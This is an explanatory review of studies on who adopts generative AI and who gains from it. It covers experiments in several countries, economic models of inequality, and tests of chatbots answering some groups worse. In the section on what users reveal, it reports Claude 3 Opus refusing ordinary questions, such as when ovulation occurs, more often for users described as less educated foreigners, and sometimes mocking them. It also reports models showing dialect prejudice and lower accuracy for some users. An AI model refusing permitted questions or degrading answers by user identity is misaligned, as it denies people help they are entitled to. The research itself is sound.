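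Chinese schoolteachers said they were more inclined to stop using AI if they worried about false answers, privacy or not knowing how the system worked, according to *Psychological Mechanisms of Generative AI Discontinuance Intention among Chinese K-12 Teachers* (2026). The study measured intentions, which teachers may not have acted on.

Experience can also make people more likely to use AI. In an experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants who had done earlier tasks with AI were more likely to use it on later ones than a control group. Participants who had done the earlier tasks without AI were not clearly less likely to use it than the control group. The paper also found that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks. Under the hot stove effect, people who overestimate a tool should correct their mistake as they keep using it, but only if they can tell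 how much time it saves them.

### Rising use since 2024

Chatbot use rose among adults of all ages between 2024 and 2026, according to Good Morning America's report on Pew Research Center findings. So early bad experiences have not kept any age group as a whole from using chatbots more, though they may still be stopping some people within each group.

But the rise doesn't show whether people who tried a chatbot and quit have gone back. Pew's 2024 question counted quitters as users, so they were already among that year's 33 percent. With the share now at 49 percent, at least 16 percent of adults must have first tried a chatbot since then, leaving aside sampling error. These people weren't in a belief trap, because they hadn't yet used a chatbot, so no bad experience could have put them off. The totals would be the same whether none or many of the 2024 quitters had returned, so finding out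 would require surveying the same people again.

Some reports point to falling use. TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?* describes a survey of 1,008 people in which heavy daily use fell 31 percent in a year. The survey is much weaker evidence than Pew's random sample. People's reasons were privacy, a preference for human contact and fear of becoming dependent, all of which they could have while still thinking that chatbots give excellent answers.

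People also leave in protest. According to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*, organizers of the QuitGPT boycott in early 2026 claimed that more than 700,000 people had pledged to cancel their paid subscriptions. A boycotter may have moved to another chatbot, but in records of ChatGPT visits alone, they would stop as suddenly as someone in a belief trap.

### Telling a trap from a settled dislike

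Suppose two fast learners each take about 1 percent of their questions to ChatGPT. After three uses, both believe it is worth −3.7 to them. The first was unlucky, and its true worth to her is 0.4. Its true worth to the second is −4, perhaps because she only looks up train times. Their browsing records look the same. If both use ChatGPT 30 more times and get answers that are average for them, in the model the first then takes 29 percent of her questions there, while the second still takes 1 percent.

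A researcher can run this test by getting people to use a chatbot for a while and then letting them decide whether to continue, as trials of training do. But a slow learner who starts with a belief of −3.7 would still take under 2 percent of her questions to ChatGPT after 30 average answers, so a researcher running a short trial would wrongly conclude that she had a settled dislike of it. Researchers could also make the opposite mistake, because the efficiency-gain experiment suggests that people may keep using AI simply because they have just used it. A good test would therefore run for months and measure how much time or quality people gain, as well as whether they keep using the tool.

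Another approach would be to use the randomness in chatbots' answers, since a chatbot can answer the same question well for one person and badly for another. A company could compare newcomers who asked the same question and, by chance, got a good or a bad first answer. If those who got a bad answer were still using the chatbot less months later, that would be strong evidence of a trap, because the two groups would otherwise be the same on average. Checking whether the gap is wider among people without a college education than among graduates would also test the learning divide without assuming a starting belief.

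## Experiments that give everyone the same tool

Ma and colleagues' estimates can be wrong if people misjudge how useful ChatGPT is. Randomised experiments avoid this problem because researchers measure the results directly and participants don't have to discover for themselves that the chatbot is useful. These experiments show how much the chatbot helps people who are given it, but not how many of them would have used it on their own.

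### A business problem in Argentina

Cruces and colleagues designed their experiment to compare people with different amounts of schooling. Between September and November 2025, 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 completed it online. Of these, 654 had finished more than half of a university or similar course. The other 520 had finished less than half of one or had stopped at a high school diploma. The researchers drew the line at halfway because Argentina's public universities charge no tuition and have open admission, so many people enroll and soon leave.

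Each participant got an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or a home appliance store. They had to read a report with a chart and a table, explain what had gone wrong and propose a solution. Good answers earned gift cards worth up to about $18. Randomly chosen participants also got a chat assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and already had the report.

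Answers earned 0 to 10 points, two-thirds of them for content and one-third for writing. The table gives scores in standard deviations (SD) above the average of less educated people who worked without AI. The last row gives scores on questions that everyone answered afterwards without AI.

| | Less educated, no AI | Less educated, AI | More educated, no AI | More educated, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
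| Overall score (SD) | 0 | 1.24 | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Found the cause of the problem | 50% | 84% | 65% | 88% |
| Minutes on the task | 10.7 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| Follow-up score (SD) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Access to the assistant raised scores by 1.242 SD among less educated people and 0.834 SD among more educated people, which cut the gap between them from 0.548 to 0.139 SD. Less educated people with the assistant did much better than more educated people without it. The best estimate of the narrowing is 0.41 SD, but the data are consistent with anything from 0.17 to 0.65 SD, so the assistant may have closed as little as just under a third of the gap or as much as all of it.

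Part of the narrowing may come from the scoring scale, which stopped at 10. With AI, 21 percent of the more educated people scored at or near the top, compared with 13 percent of the less educated. On a harder task, the more educated might have pulled further ahead. Time is the only measure on which the gap didn't narrow. The more educated saved a minute and a half and the less educated about a minute, though that difference could be due to chance.

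### After the assistant was gone

As soon as participants had sent their reply, they had to explain the cause of the problem again and answer two multiple-choice questions, without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.171 SD higher than those who hadn't. The more educated gained 0.071 SD, which could be due to chance. The whole gain came from the question about the cause, which the assistant had often just explained to them. On the multiple-choice questions, people who had used the assistant did slightly worse, but this difference could also be due to chance.

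These questions came minutes later and concerned the same problem, so they tested whether people had taken in the answer, not whether they could solve the next problem alone.

Cruces and colleagues also grouped the people who had the assistant by how much of the task they asked it to help with and how long they spent. In the table, "more" and "less" mean above and below the median for participants with the assistant.

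| Help from the assistant | Time on the task | Task score (SD) | Follow-up score (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | More | 1.88 | 0.73 |
| More | Less | 1.97 | 0.07 |
| Less | More | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Less | Less | 0.55 | −0.15 |

People who relied on the assistant and finished quickly handed in excellent answers, but minutes later they were barely better at explaining the problem than less educated people who had never had the assistant. The pattern was the same in both education groups. Participants chose how long to spend, so those who took longer may simply have been more conscientious. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for education, age, gender and work experience, but none of these measures conscientiousness.

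Using AI can also leave people worse off when they later work without it. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, describe an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better on practice mathematics problems but worse in the exam, which they took without it. A version designed as a tutor, which limited the help it gave, largely avoided this harm. The Argentine experiment found no such harm in either education group, but it lasted about 20 minutes.

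### Who used the assistant better

Among people who had the assistant, 81 percent of the less educated and 86 percent of the more educated used it. Users in both groups sent it about three messages on average and asked for help with about 61 percent of the task. More educated users gave it somewhat more detailed instructions on how to work through the problem. They were more likely to spread their request over several planned steps (22 percent, compared with 14) and less likely to paste the assistant's answer unchanged into their reply (60 percent, compared with 70).

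Cruces and colleagues think these differences help explain why a gap remained, but the effect looks small in their own data. The best predictor of users' scores was how much of the task they asked for help with, which accounts for 42 percent of the variation, and the two groups didn't differ on this. Users who gave more detailed instructions tended to score higher, but at the rate the researchers found, the difference in detail between the groups would explain only about 0.04 of the remaining 0.14 SD gap.

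Pasting in the assistant's answer doesn't seem to have lowered people's scores. Those who used its text unchanged scored about 0.1 SD higher than those who used part of it, and about 0.75 SD higher than those who put it in their own words. Some may have pasted the answer because it was already good. Still, on this task the assistant's text was usually good enough to hand in, and most people who changed it didn't improve it.

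### Grading and dropouts

Another AI model, GPT-5-mini, graded each answer ten times against a detailed scoring guide. Because AI might prefer text written by AI, two economics students also graded a tenth of the answers by hand, without knowing who had used the assistant. Their marks and the model's had correlations above 0.9. Grading by models from Anthropic and Google changed the size of each group's gain but hardly changed the difference between the groups' gains. The researchers had told the students not to mark down answers that seemed too good, whereas a real boss who suspected a chatbot might be less generous.

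Of the 1,795 people who started, 35 percent didn't finish. The rate was similar with the assistant (36 percent) and without it (34 percent), so dropping out probably doesn't explain the gains. But the results apply to people willing to finish a demanding exercise. Participants also needed a personal computer, which excluded slightly more of the less educated. If the people without one were less used to office software, the experiment probably overstates how much the assistant would help less educated people in general.

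About 13 percent of the people without the assistant seem to have used AI anyway. The researchers inferred this because these people left the page, and then their text had emojis or chatbot formatting or suddenly got longer. This cheating makes the measured gains from access smaller than the gains from use.

### When use is unequal

The narrowing depends on both groups having the assistant. Outside an experiment, the less educated are less likely to use AI, and this can outweigh their larger gain. Suppose that people who adopt AI gain as much as people gained from access in Argentina, and everyone else gains nothing. The gap between the groups' averages is then

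gap = 0.548 + 0.834 × share of more educated who use AI − 1.242 × share of less educated who use AI

Less educated people gain more from using AI, so the gap grows only if they adopt it at less than about 67 percent (0.834 ÷ 1.242) of the rate of the more educated. The table applies this formula to American survey figures on AI use by education.

| Situation | Less educated who use AI | More educated who use AI | Ratio | Gap (SD) |
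|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0% | 0% | – | 0.55 |
| Everyone uses AI | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Personal use: high school graduates and people with a bachelor's degree | 46% | 67% | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Any use in two months: people without a high school diploma and with a bachelor's degree | 33% | 75% | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Daily personal use: high school graduates and people with a bachelor's degree | 8% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.62 |

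Based on the survey of personal use, AI would leave the gap almost unchanged, even though less educated people gain 50% more than the more educated when they adopt it. Based on the other two surveys, it would widen the gap.

The American groups don't match the Argentine ones, and everyone in the experiment had at least a high school diploma, so the last column is only an illustration. The threshold is also uncertain, because the margins of error on the two gains allow any value from about 0.5 to 0.85. A ratio of 0.69 falls inside that range, while 0.40 and 0.44 fall below it.

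Allowing for people who ignored the assistant, and for those who used AI without permission, hardly changes the threshold. The gains per actual user would be about 1.77 and 1.17 SD, still a ratio of about two-thirds. Selection could matter more, because the less educated people who choose to adopt AI may be the ones with most to gain. The gap would then grow only if their adoption rate were even lower relative to that of more educated people. But if less educated users also open AI less often, adoption rates alone make AI look more equalizing than it is.

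### Levelling within one occupation

The idea that AI levels performance comes mainly from experiments that became public in 2023, all of them within a single kind of work. Cruces and colleagues summarize three:

| Study | Participants | Average effect | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 444 college-educated professionals doing writing tasks | Quality up 0.45 SD, time down 0.83 SD | Weaker writers |
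| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,172 customer-support agents | 15% more problems solved per hour | Novices and weaker agents, up 30 to 34% |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 management consultants | 12% more tasks, done 25% faster | Weaker half, up about 43%, compared with 17% for the stronger half |

Later researchers have mostly accepted these numbers but questioned how widely they apply. Dang and Nguyen point out that the support agents' assistant had learned from the most successful agents' conversations, so it passed their know-how on to novices. The consultants' figures come from tasks that the AI handled well. On a task beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't.

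Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, objects that such experiments compare people who do the same tasks, so they can't show what happens to inequality between occupations, or between junior and senior staff, whose tasks usually differ. This objection also applies to the Argentine experiment, in which everyone answered the same boss. Such experiments also mostly study AI that helps workers, not AI that replaces them. Some later studies found that experienced software developers gained more, but those rely mainly on records of work outside the laboratory.

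### Small businesses in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested AI on open-ended problems. They recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses through Facebook ads and randomly assigned each to get either unlimited use of a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp or a standard business guide, which earlier research suggested almost nobody would use. The assistant answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The owners reported their revenue and profits in four surveys over the next two months, and 97 percent completed all four.

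The assistant had no detectable effect on average. But according to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, it made the weaker half of businesses do nearly 10 percent worse, while the stronger half may have done over 15 percent better. The gap between the two effects was just over 0.20 standard deviations, down from 0.27 in the 2024 draft.

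Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. By then the typical owner had almost two dozen suggestions to choose from. Weaker owners were especially likely to cut prices and advertise more, which costs money and doesn't suit every business. Stronger owners picked changes that suited their own businesses, such as a way to get power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

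This explanation comes from an exploratory reading of the chats and survey answers, so it is less well supported than the difference in performance. The result does not contradict the Argentine one, because the typical Kenyan owner had a college degree and "weaker" here means less successful in business, not less educated.

### Student debaters in Spain

*When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) tested ChatGPT on 142 undergraduates at two Spanish universities in March and April 2023. The students held one-on-one debates on policy questions such as rent control, where they couldn't read out a chatbot's answer when an opponent interrupted with an objection. After a first round without AI, a randomly chosen half received 20 minutes of training and could use ChatGPT to prepare, while the others could use only ordinary internet resources. Three expert judges scored a recording of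 each debate without knowing what the experiment was about.

ChatGPT raised scores by 2.2 percent on average, which could be due to chance. Students in the top half of the first round gained 5.2 percent, or 0.47 SD, while the bottom half gained nothing. Students on merit scholarships gained 12 percent, and the rest a statistically insignificant 1.7 percent. ChatGPT helped weaker students present their case more clearly, but it didn't help them with credible evidence or rebuttal.

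Roldán-Monés argues that AI levels performance when people can copy its answer and favors the more able when they can't. He notes that the customer-support agents passed on more than 80 percent of the assistant's suggested replies automatically. The debate results fit this account but don't test it, because every student had the same kind of task. A test would have to give the same students one task where they could copy the AI's answer and one where they couldn't. The sample is also small, with about 35 students in each half of each group, so the estimate of 0.47 SD could be far from the true effect. And since only the ChatGPT group received training, the better debaters may have gained from the training as well as from the tool.

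### Self-study in Texas

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) found that skill with AI, not grades, separated the winners from the losers. For three days, 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates, spent at least three hours a day teaching themselves about language models. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except a language model.

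Students with ChatGPT averaged 56 percent on the final exam, compared with 48 percent for the others. Students with high grades didn't gain more than those with low grades, and prior knowledge of the subject didn't make a clear difference either. But students who were better at writing prompts and checking the answers gained more. Beginners with this skill gained the most, while beginners without it gained little.

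Some of the beginners with ChatGPT also got a map of the topics to study, in a recommended order. They scored 45 percent on average, compared with 38 percent for beginners without a map, and their scores were less spread out. The map helped most among beginners who were less skilled with AI. An extra hour of study a day didn't help. The map's benefit could be due to chance, but it suggests that some people get little from a chatbot because they don't know what to ask, and that a page of guidance could reduce this problem.

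The central result needs more support. The paper first lists skill with AI among the things students rated in themselves, then says the researchers inferred it from behavior instead. People who are good at using ChatGPT probably also know more about language models, the subject of the exam, and the 15-question test beforehand may not have captured all of that knowledge. Twenty students also dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, and nine from the group with it. If the weaker students left the group without ChatGPT, those who remained did better than the full group would have, and the experiment understates the average gain.

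### British adults with ChatGPT accounts

All three studies above compared people of fairly similar schooling. *No Great Equalizer* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2023) compared graduates with non-graduates and found that AI helped both groups equally. In July 2023 the researchers had 1,041 British adults improve a rude email, assess two essays on whether the state should pay everyone a basic income, and answer questions about a difficult text. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

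ChatGPT raised scores by 0.61 SD on the email, 0.41 on the essays and 0.92 on the difficult text, and people finished faster. Graduates and non-graduates gained about the same, so the small gap between them remained. Graduates scored higher on all three tasks, but the difference was statistically significant only on the difficult text.

Everyone in the sample already had a ChatGPT account, compared with only 16 percent of the 34,211 people YouGov polled that spring. Non-graduates who had signed up by then were probably more confident with technology and text than most non-graduates. This may be why schooling made less difference in Britain than in Argentina.

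### When AI levels and when it divides

These experiments suggest that the outcome depends on how much the user has to judge. Dang and Nguyen call this the judgment burden, the expertise and effort a person needs to tell usable AI output from unusable. It depends on how much the quality of the output varies and on who has to check it. The burden is heaviest for people who know least about the subject, so AI should help them most when someone else does the checking. In Argentina, the assistant's answer was usually good enough to hand in, while the Kenyan owners had to choose among two dozen suggestions. In the British experiment, ChatGPT helped least with the essays, which had no right answer. The spread in scores relative to the average grew on the essays and shrank on the other two tasks.

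Dang and Nguyen tried to test the idea in a first-year economics course at a British university. For one half of the course, the lecturer used Google's NotebookLM, which draws only on documents the user uploads, to make podcasts, answers to common questions and study guides. A teaching assistant checked and corrected these materials before students saw them. The other half had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before.

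Marks in the half of the course with the new materials rose by 2.34 out of 50 more than the comparison predicted, and about three-quarters of this came from the bottom fifth of marks. That fits the theory, but Dang and Nguyen acknowledge that ordinary study guides might have done the same, since no students received unchecked AI materials. The comparison also uses two groups of 85 different students, not random assignment, and students may have moved revision time from one half to the other. When the researchers left out the lowest marks from the earlier year, the average gain weakened, though the share of marks below 60 percent still fell.

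Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveling Up or Leveling Down?*, gave business students access to generative AI in time-limited exams with ill-defined questions. In theory, these should have favored stronger students, but weaker students did better and stronger students did worse. Few people would count the narrower gap as a success, since it came partly from the stronger students' losses. Under time pressure, strong students may waste time checking AI output or accept something worse than they would have written.

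How much AI narrows a gap also depends on how large the gap is without it. If a chatbot brings everyone close to the same standard, it closes most of the original gap, which was larger in Argentina than in Britain. Researchers partly determine the gap's size when they choose the task. Cruces and colleagues tested theirs beforehand to make sure that less educated people would find it hard but manageable. An easier task would have left a smaller gap for AI to close.

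### Why the direction can change as AI improves

In the model by Benzell and Myers, the gap grows again once AI beats both workers at a task, because the stronger one is still better at the tasks AI can't do. Judgment can be one of those tasks. In a simple version of the model, suppose that

result = draft quality^(1 − w) × judgment^w

where w is how much of the result depends on judgment. A stronger worker has a skill of 4 at both drafting and judging, and a weaker one has 1 at both. Without AI they produce 4 and 1, a gap of 3, whatever w is. Now both get an AI that drafts at level 9.

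| w | Stronger worker | Weaker worker | Gap | Stronger ÷ weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 7.35 | 5.20 | 2.15 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 4.90 | 1.73 | 3.17 | 2.8 |

The gap disappears if the answer can be used unchanged. At w = 0.5 it is the same as without AI, and at higher values of w it is wider. This threshold also changes as AI improves. With an AI that drafts at level 16, the gap is 3.3 even at w = 0.25, where a less capable AI narrowed it.

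By contrast, the ratio of the stronger worker's output to the weaker one's, shown in the last column, doesn't rise as the AI improves. It is four without AI and lower in every row with AI. So in this version of the model, whether AI ends up widening inequality depends on whether we measure inequality as a difference or a ratio. Benzell and Myers use the difference, as most of the experiments do. Pay often rises in proportion to output, so the ratio may be the better guide to relative pay.

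The example assumes that the stronger worker is better at both tasks, and some evidence suggests that skills do go together in this way. Among 1,618 Americans who had taken the SAT, a college admissions test, Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between math scores and reading and writing scores. The correlation was positive in every industry and occupation they examined. When skills are positively correlated, the model predicts that AI will narrow gaps while it is better than the weakest workers but not the best. Most of the early experiments fit this prediction.

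Inside a firm the pattern can reverse, because employers tend to hire people of similar overall ability. Suppose one analyst has a skill of 4 at writing and 1 at calculation, and a colleague has 1 and 4. If output is the square root of the two skills multiplied together, both produce 2. AI that writes at level 4 raises the colleague's output to 4 but leaves the first analyst's at 2. An experiment within one company could therefore find that AI widens gaps, while the same tool given to the whole population narrows them. In the model, gaps close fastest when AI improves at all the tasks in a job at a similar pace.

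The model can't explain why the weaker Kenyan owners did worse, because it assumes that people use AI only where it does better than they would. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that such results suggest people have mistaken beliefs about what AI can do. The model is more useful for predicting how much people who use AI well will gain than who will be misled by it.

### Age, gender and ethnicity

Of these experiments, only the British one set out to test whether AI helps people differently by age and sex. Haslberger and colleagues had predicted that older people and women would gain less, and their results supported the prediction for age. People under 36 did little or no better than those over 50 without ChatGPT, but scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher with it on a five-point scale, depending on the task. The difference in gains was clearest on the difficult text and weaker on the email, and it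 remained when the researchers took degrees into account.

Differences in use may explain part of this. The estimate includes everyone the researchers encouraged to use ChatGPT, whether or not they used it, and older people seemed more hesitant even when encouraged. Both explanations fit the browsing study, in which Ma and colleagues estimated that older users gained less from each use.

Men and women gained about the same in quality, although more of the men were regular users (33 percent, compared with 24). Men saved slightly more time, but the difference was statistically significant only on the difficult text. This is evidence against a large male advantage when both sexes use the same chatbot for the same task. It doesn't directly contradict Ma and colleagues' fourfold difference in odds, which compares ChatGPT with a search engine and depends on the questions men and women choose to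 ask.

The other experiments provide little evidence about these groups. Cruces and colleagues used age and gender only to adjust their estimates, and nobody in their sample was over 45. Otis and colleagues made sure that both of their groups had similar shares of men and women, but they planned their main comparison around business performance, and half of the owners were 26 or younger. Roldán-Monés studied students, as did Anand and Idan. Of these experiments, only the British one included significant numbers of people in their fifties and older, who use chatbots least, and all of them had accounts.

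Most experiments are too small to compare groups well. It takes about four times as many people to detect a difference between two groups' gains as to detect an average gain of the same size. With 1,000 participants split evenly between men and women, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.35 SD, which is most of the average gain on some of the British tasks. Scores from before the experiment can make smaller differences detectable, but the British experiment had none.

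The problem is worse for ethnicity. None of these experiments set out to compare ethnic groups. In a sample of 1,000, a group that makes up a tenth of participants would have to gain about 0.6 SD more or less than everyone else for researchers to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference of 0.2 SD would take about 9,000 people, or fewer if the experiment recruited equal numbers from each group.

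## Whether chatbots answer some groups worse than others

The experiments above gave everyone the same chatbot, but a chatbot can answer some people worse than others. It may work less well in the user's language or dialect. It may also change its answer because of something she has revealed about herself, such as her schooling or name, or give a weaker answer because of how she worded the request. The first two problems would add to the utility divide however skilled the user is, while the third depends partly on her skill.

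### Language and dialect

Newer models haven't closed the gap between English and other languages. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested two versions of Google's Gemini on law exam questions in English and German. Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well in German as the older Gemini 1.5 Flash did in English, but it still did better in English than in German. This comparison assumes that the questions were equally hard in both languages. German is well represented online, so speakers of smaller languages may face a larger gap.

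Differences between dialects of English look smaller. For *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite questions from three standard tests in the grammar of six dialects. The table shows the share of questions that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered correctly in three of those dialects.

| Questions | Standard American English | African American English | Indian English | Singaporean English |
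|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from Google users | 87.7% | 85.8% | 85.4% | 84.6% |
| Science exam questions | 97.7% | 97.0% | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 71.5% | 69.2% | 68.8% | 68.7% |

The paper's abstract mentions drops of up to 20 percent, but that figure counts only questions the model had answered correctly in standard English, so its score could only fall. On the 57-subject exam, Gemma 2B, a very small Google model, missed 15.6 percent of those questions when they were in African American English. But its accuracy on all the questions went from 34.1 to 34.2 percent, because it gained about as many correct answers as it lost.

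The problem may also be worse than tests with the software show. Pan and colleagues cite research in which accuracy fell further on questions people had written in African American English themselves. They warn that their results may not apply to newer and larger models.

Language models can understand a dialect and still be prejudiced against the people who use it. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 versions of five language models by giving them tweets in African American English and in standard English, some of them matched for meaning, and asking about the writers. The models linked writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 percent of writers of African American English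 and 62.1 percent of writers of standard English. Larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced. Training on human feedback made models more positive about African Americans when the researchers named the group, but it didn't reduce the prejudice against the dialect.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found the same kind of prejudice in three newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The models rated tweets in African American English as less intelligent, polite and articulate than standard English versions with the same meaning. The gap in ratings grew when a model was given both versions together, as it might be when ranking job applicants, though not consistently across other versions of Llama.

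These studies test what models infer about a writer, not how well they help her. The prejudice could keep her from getting a job if an employer uses such a model to screen applicants, but it adds to the utility divide only if it also worsens the answers she gets.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. When the user said in standard English that he was Black, the models refused more often, and their answers were less like Wikipedia's text. When the request was in African American English and didn't mention the user's race, the models almost never refused, and their answers were slightly more like Wikipedia's but more negative in tone, especially about politics and religion.

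So in this test, answers worsened more when users stated their race than when they wrote in dialect. But only one line of each request was in dialect, the researchers had drafted that line with help from AI, and a sentence can resemble one in Wikipedia without being useful.

### What users reveal about themselves

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short description of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 about science and 817 about common misconceptions. In their most controlled comparison, the descriptions for each country were nearly identical apart from the user's education. The table shows the share of science questions each model answered correctly.

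| Description of the user | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

GPT-4 did about equally well for everyone. Claude's accuracy fell by 4 points when the user was described as a less educated American and by 26 when the user was described as a less educated Iranian. Llama's fell by 12 to 23 points with every description, and it did worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one, so its losses weren't mainly due to schooling. On the questions about misconceptions, Llama did better with any of these descriptions than with none.

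Other descriptions were closer to caricature. One was of Alexei, who came from a small Russian village, had little schooling, wrote in broken English and liked fishing and old cars. With descriptions like this, all three models, including GPT-4, did significantly worse on the misconception questions for less educated users.

Claude also refused to answer almost 11 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent when it had no description of the user. It wouldn't tell one of them when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, although it answered the same question for others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44 percent of those Claude gave to less educated users.

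Some of Claude's answers suggest that it misread the task. When asked how to beat inflation, it replied in broken English that people in its village didn't worry about such things. It seems to have played the person in the description instead of answering him, perhaps because nothing separated the description from the question that followed. This is still a failure, but it may be rarer in ordinary use, where few people introduce themselves at length before asking a question.

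Chatbots that remember past conversations could make the problem more common, because details such as a user's job, schooling or country may carry over from earlier chats. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) added user profiles to the memory of 15 models and tested how well the models understood other people's emotions. The profiles significantly changed the scores of 11 models, nearly always lowering them. Several of the stronger models also scored differently for wealthy, well-connected users than for users facing economic or social barriers.

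The differences by age look smaller. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared models' responses to users aged 18 to 34, 35 to 54, and 55 and over. Most differences in average score were below 0.01, and the largest was 0.039, on questions about benefits when users stated their age. On one set of questions, the difference between the two older groups changed direction depending on whether a statement, a name or earlier messages indicated the user's age.

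None of these later studies puts Poole-Dayan and colleagues' factual questions to the strongest models of 2026. Claude 3 Opus is several generations old, so its 26-point drop is weak evidence about current versions of Claude. The newer results suggest that personal details still affect answers, but they don't show that less educated users still get more wrong answers.

### Tests with names

OpenAI tested its own models for differences by gender and ethnicity. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, took first messages from real ChatGPT conversations and had six models answer each one several times, changing only the user's stored name. Another language model graded the answers on criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. The grades didn't differ significantly between men's and women's names, or between names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic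 and White Americans.

The researchers also looked for harmful stereotypes, such as a model advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor. Because answers vary by chance, they subtracted the cases in which the stereotype ran the other way, which left a rate for gender below 0.1 percent of pairs of answers. The rate was highest when users asked for a story. It was then more than 2 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, and below 1 percent for the others. Human raters mostly agreed with the grading model about gender stereotypes but less so about racial ones, so the results on ethnicity are less certain.

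This test is better evidence about everyday use than tests with invented biographies, because its requests were real. But they were all in English and came from paying subscribers, and ChatGPT knew the user's name in only about 15 percent of chats. Since each request stayed the same while the name changed, the test can't detect worse answers that result from how a group writes or what it asks about.

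The study makes unequal answers to the same question a less likely explanation for Ma and colleagues' finding that men's odds of choosing ChatGPT over search were four times women's. In early 2023, ChatGPT also couldn't yet remember users between conversations, so it would rarely have known who was asking.

### Feedback to male and female students

Answers can also differ without one being clearly worse. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, had six models comment on 600 school essays. In one test they swapped gendered words, such as "he" and "she". In another they left the essays unchanged and told the model that the writer was John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed one. They measured how much the meaning of the feedback changed.

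Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback of all six models by about 0.3 SD, while the reverse change had no clear effect. Naming the student made no difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro or two DeepSeek models, but shifted the feedback by about 0.2 SD with GPT-5 mini, 0.6 with GPT-4o mini and 1.1 with Llama 3 8B. So the effect of naming the student had not disappeared in 2025, though it was much smaller in OpenAI's newer model.

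These numbers measure how much the feedback differed, not how good it was. After reading examples more closely, Du and colleagues report that girls got warmer but more directive comments, while boys got more encouragement to decide for themselves. The word counts show a less striking difference. In GPT-4o mini's feedback, phrases that support a student's independence made up 28% of words for John, 27.1% for Emily and 25.5% for Alex. If fewer such phrases meant worse feedback, Alex, whose gender was unstated, would have received the worst.

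The examples also came from the groups of feedback that differed most, so they exaggerate the typical difference. Swapping words in an essay often changes the people it describes, not the apparent sex of its writer. Nobody tested whether students learned less from either kind of comment.

### How people phrase requests

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied how chatbots respond to requests in imperfect English. They took real requests for writing help that Chinese speakers had made to chatbots and had a language model translate them into English at four levels of skill in each of five areas: content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 models that anyone can download and run.

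Answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale for each one-level improvement in an area. Going from the lowest to the highest level in one area would therefore add about 0.1 to 0.4 points. For comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.2 points higher. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but disorganized requests with a limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses. This matters to people who use a chatbot to sound more fluent.

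Part of this effect has little to do with English. The instructions for the lowest level of content called for vague or off-topic ideas, and even native speakers get worse answers when they leave out what they want. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with closely matched meanings, better grammar went with slightly worse answers, although better content, vocabulary and mechanics still helped. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades correlated only moderately with those of human graders (0.55). The test covered only first answers, so it can't show how much of the gap a follow-up question would close, and it didn't include the models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

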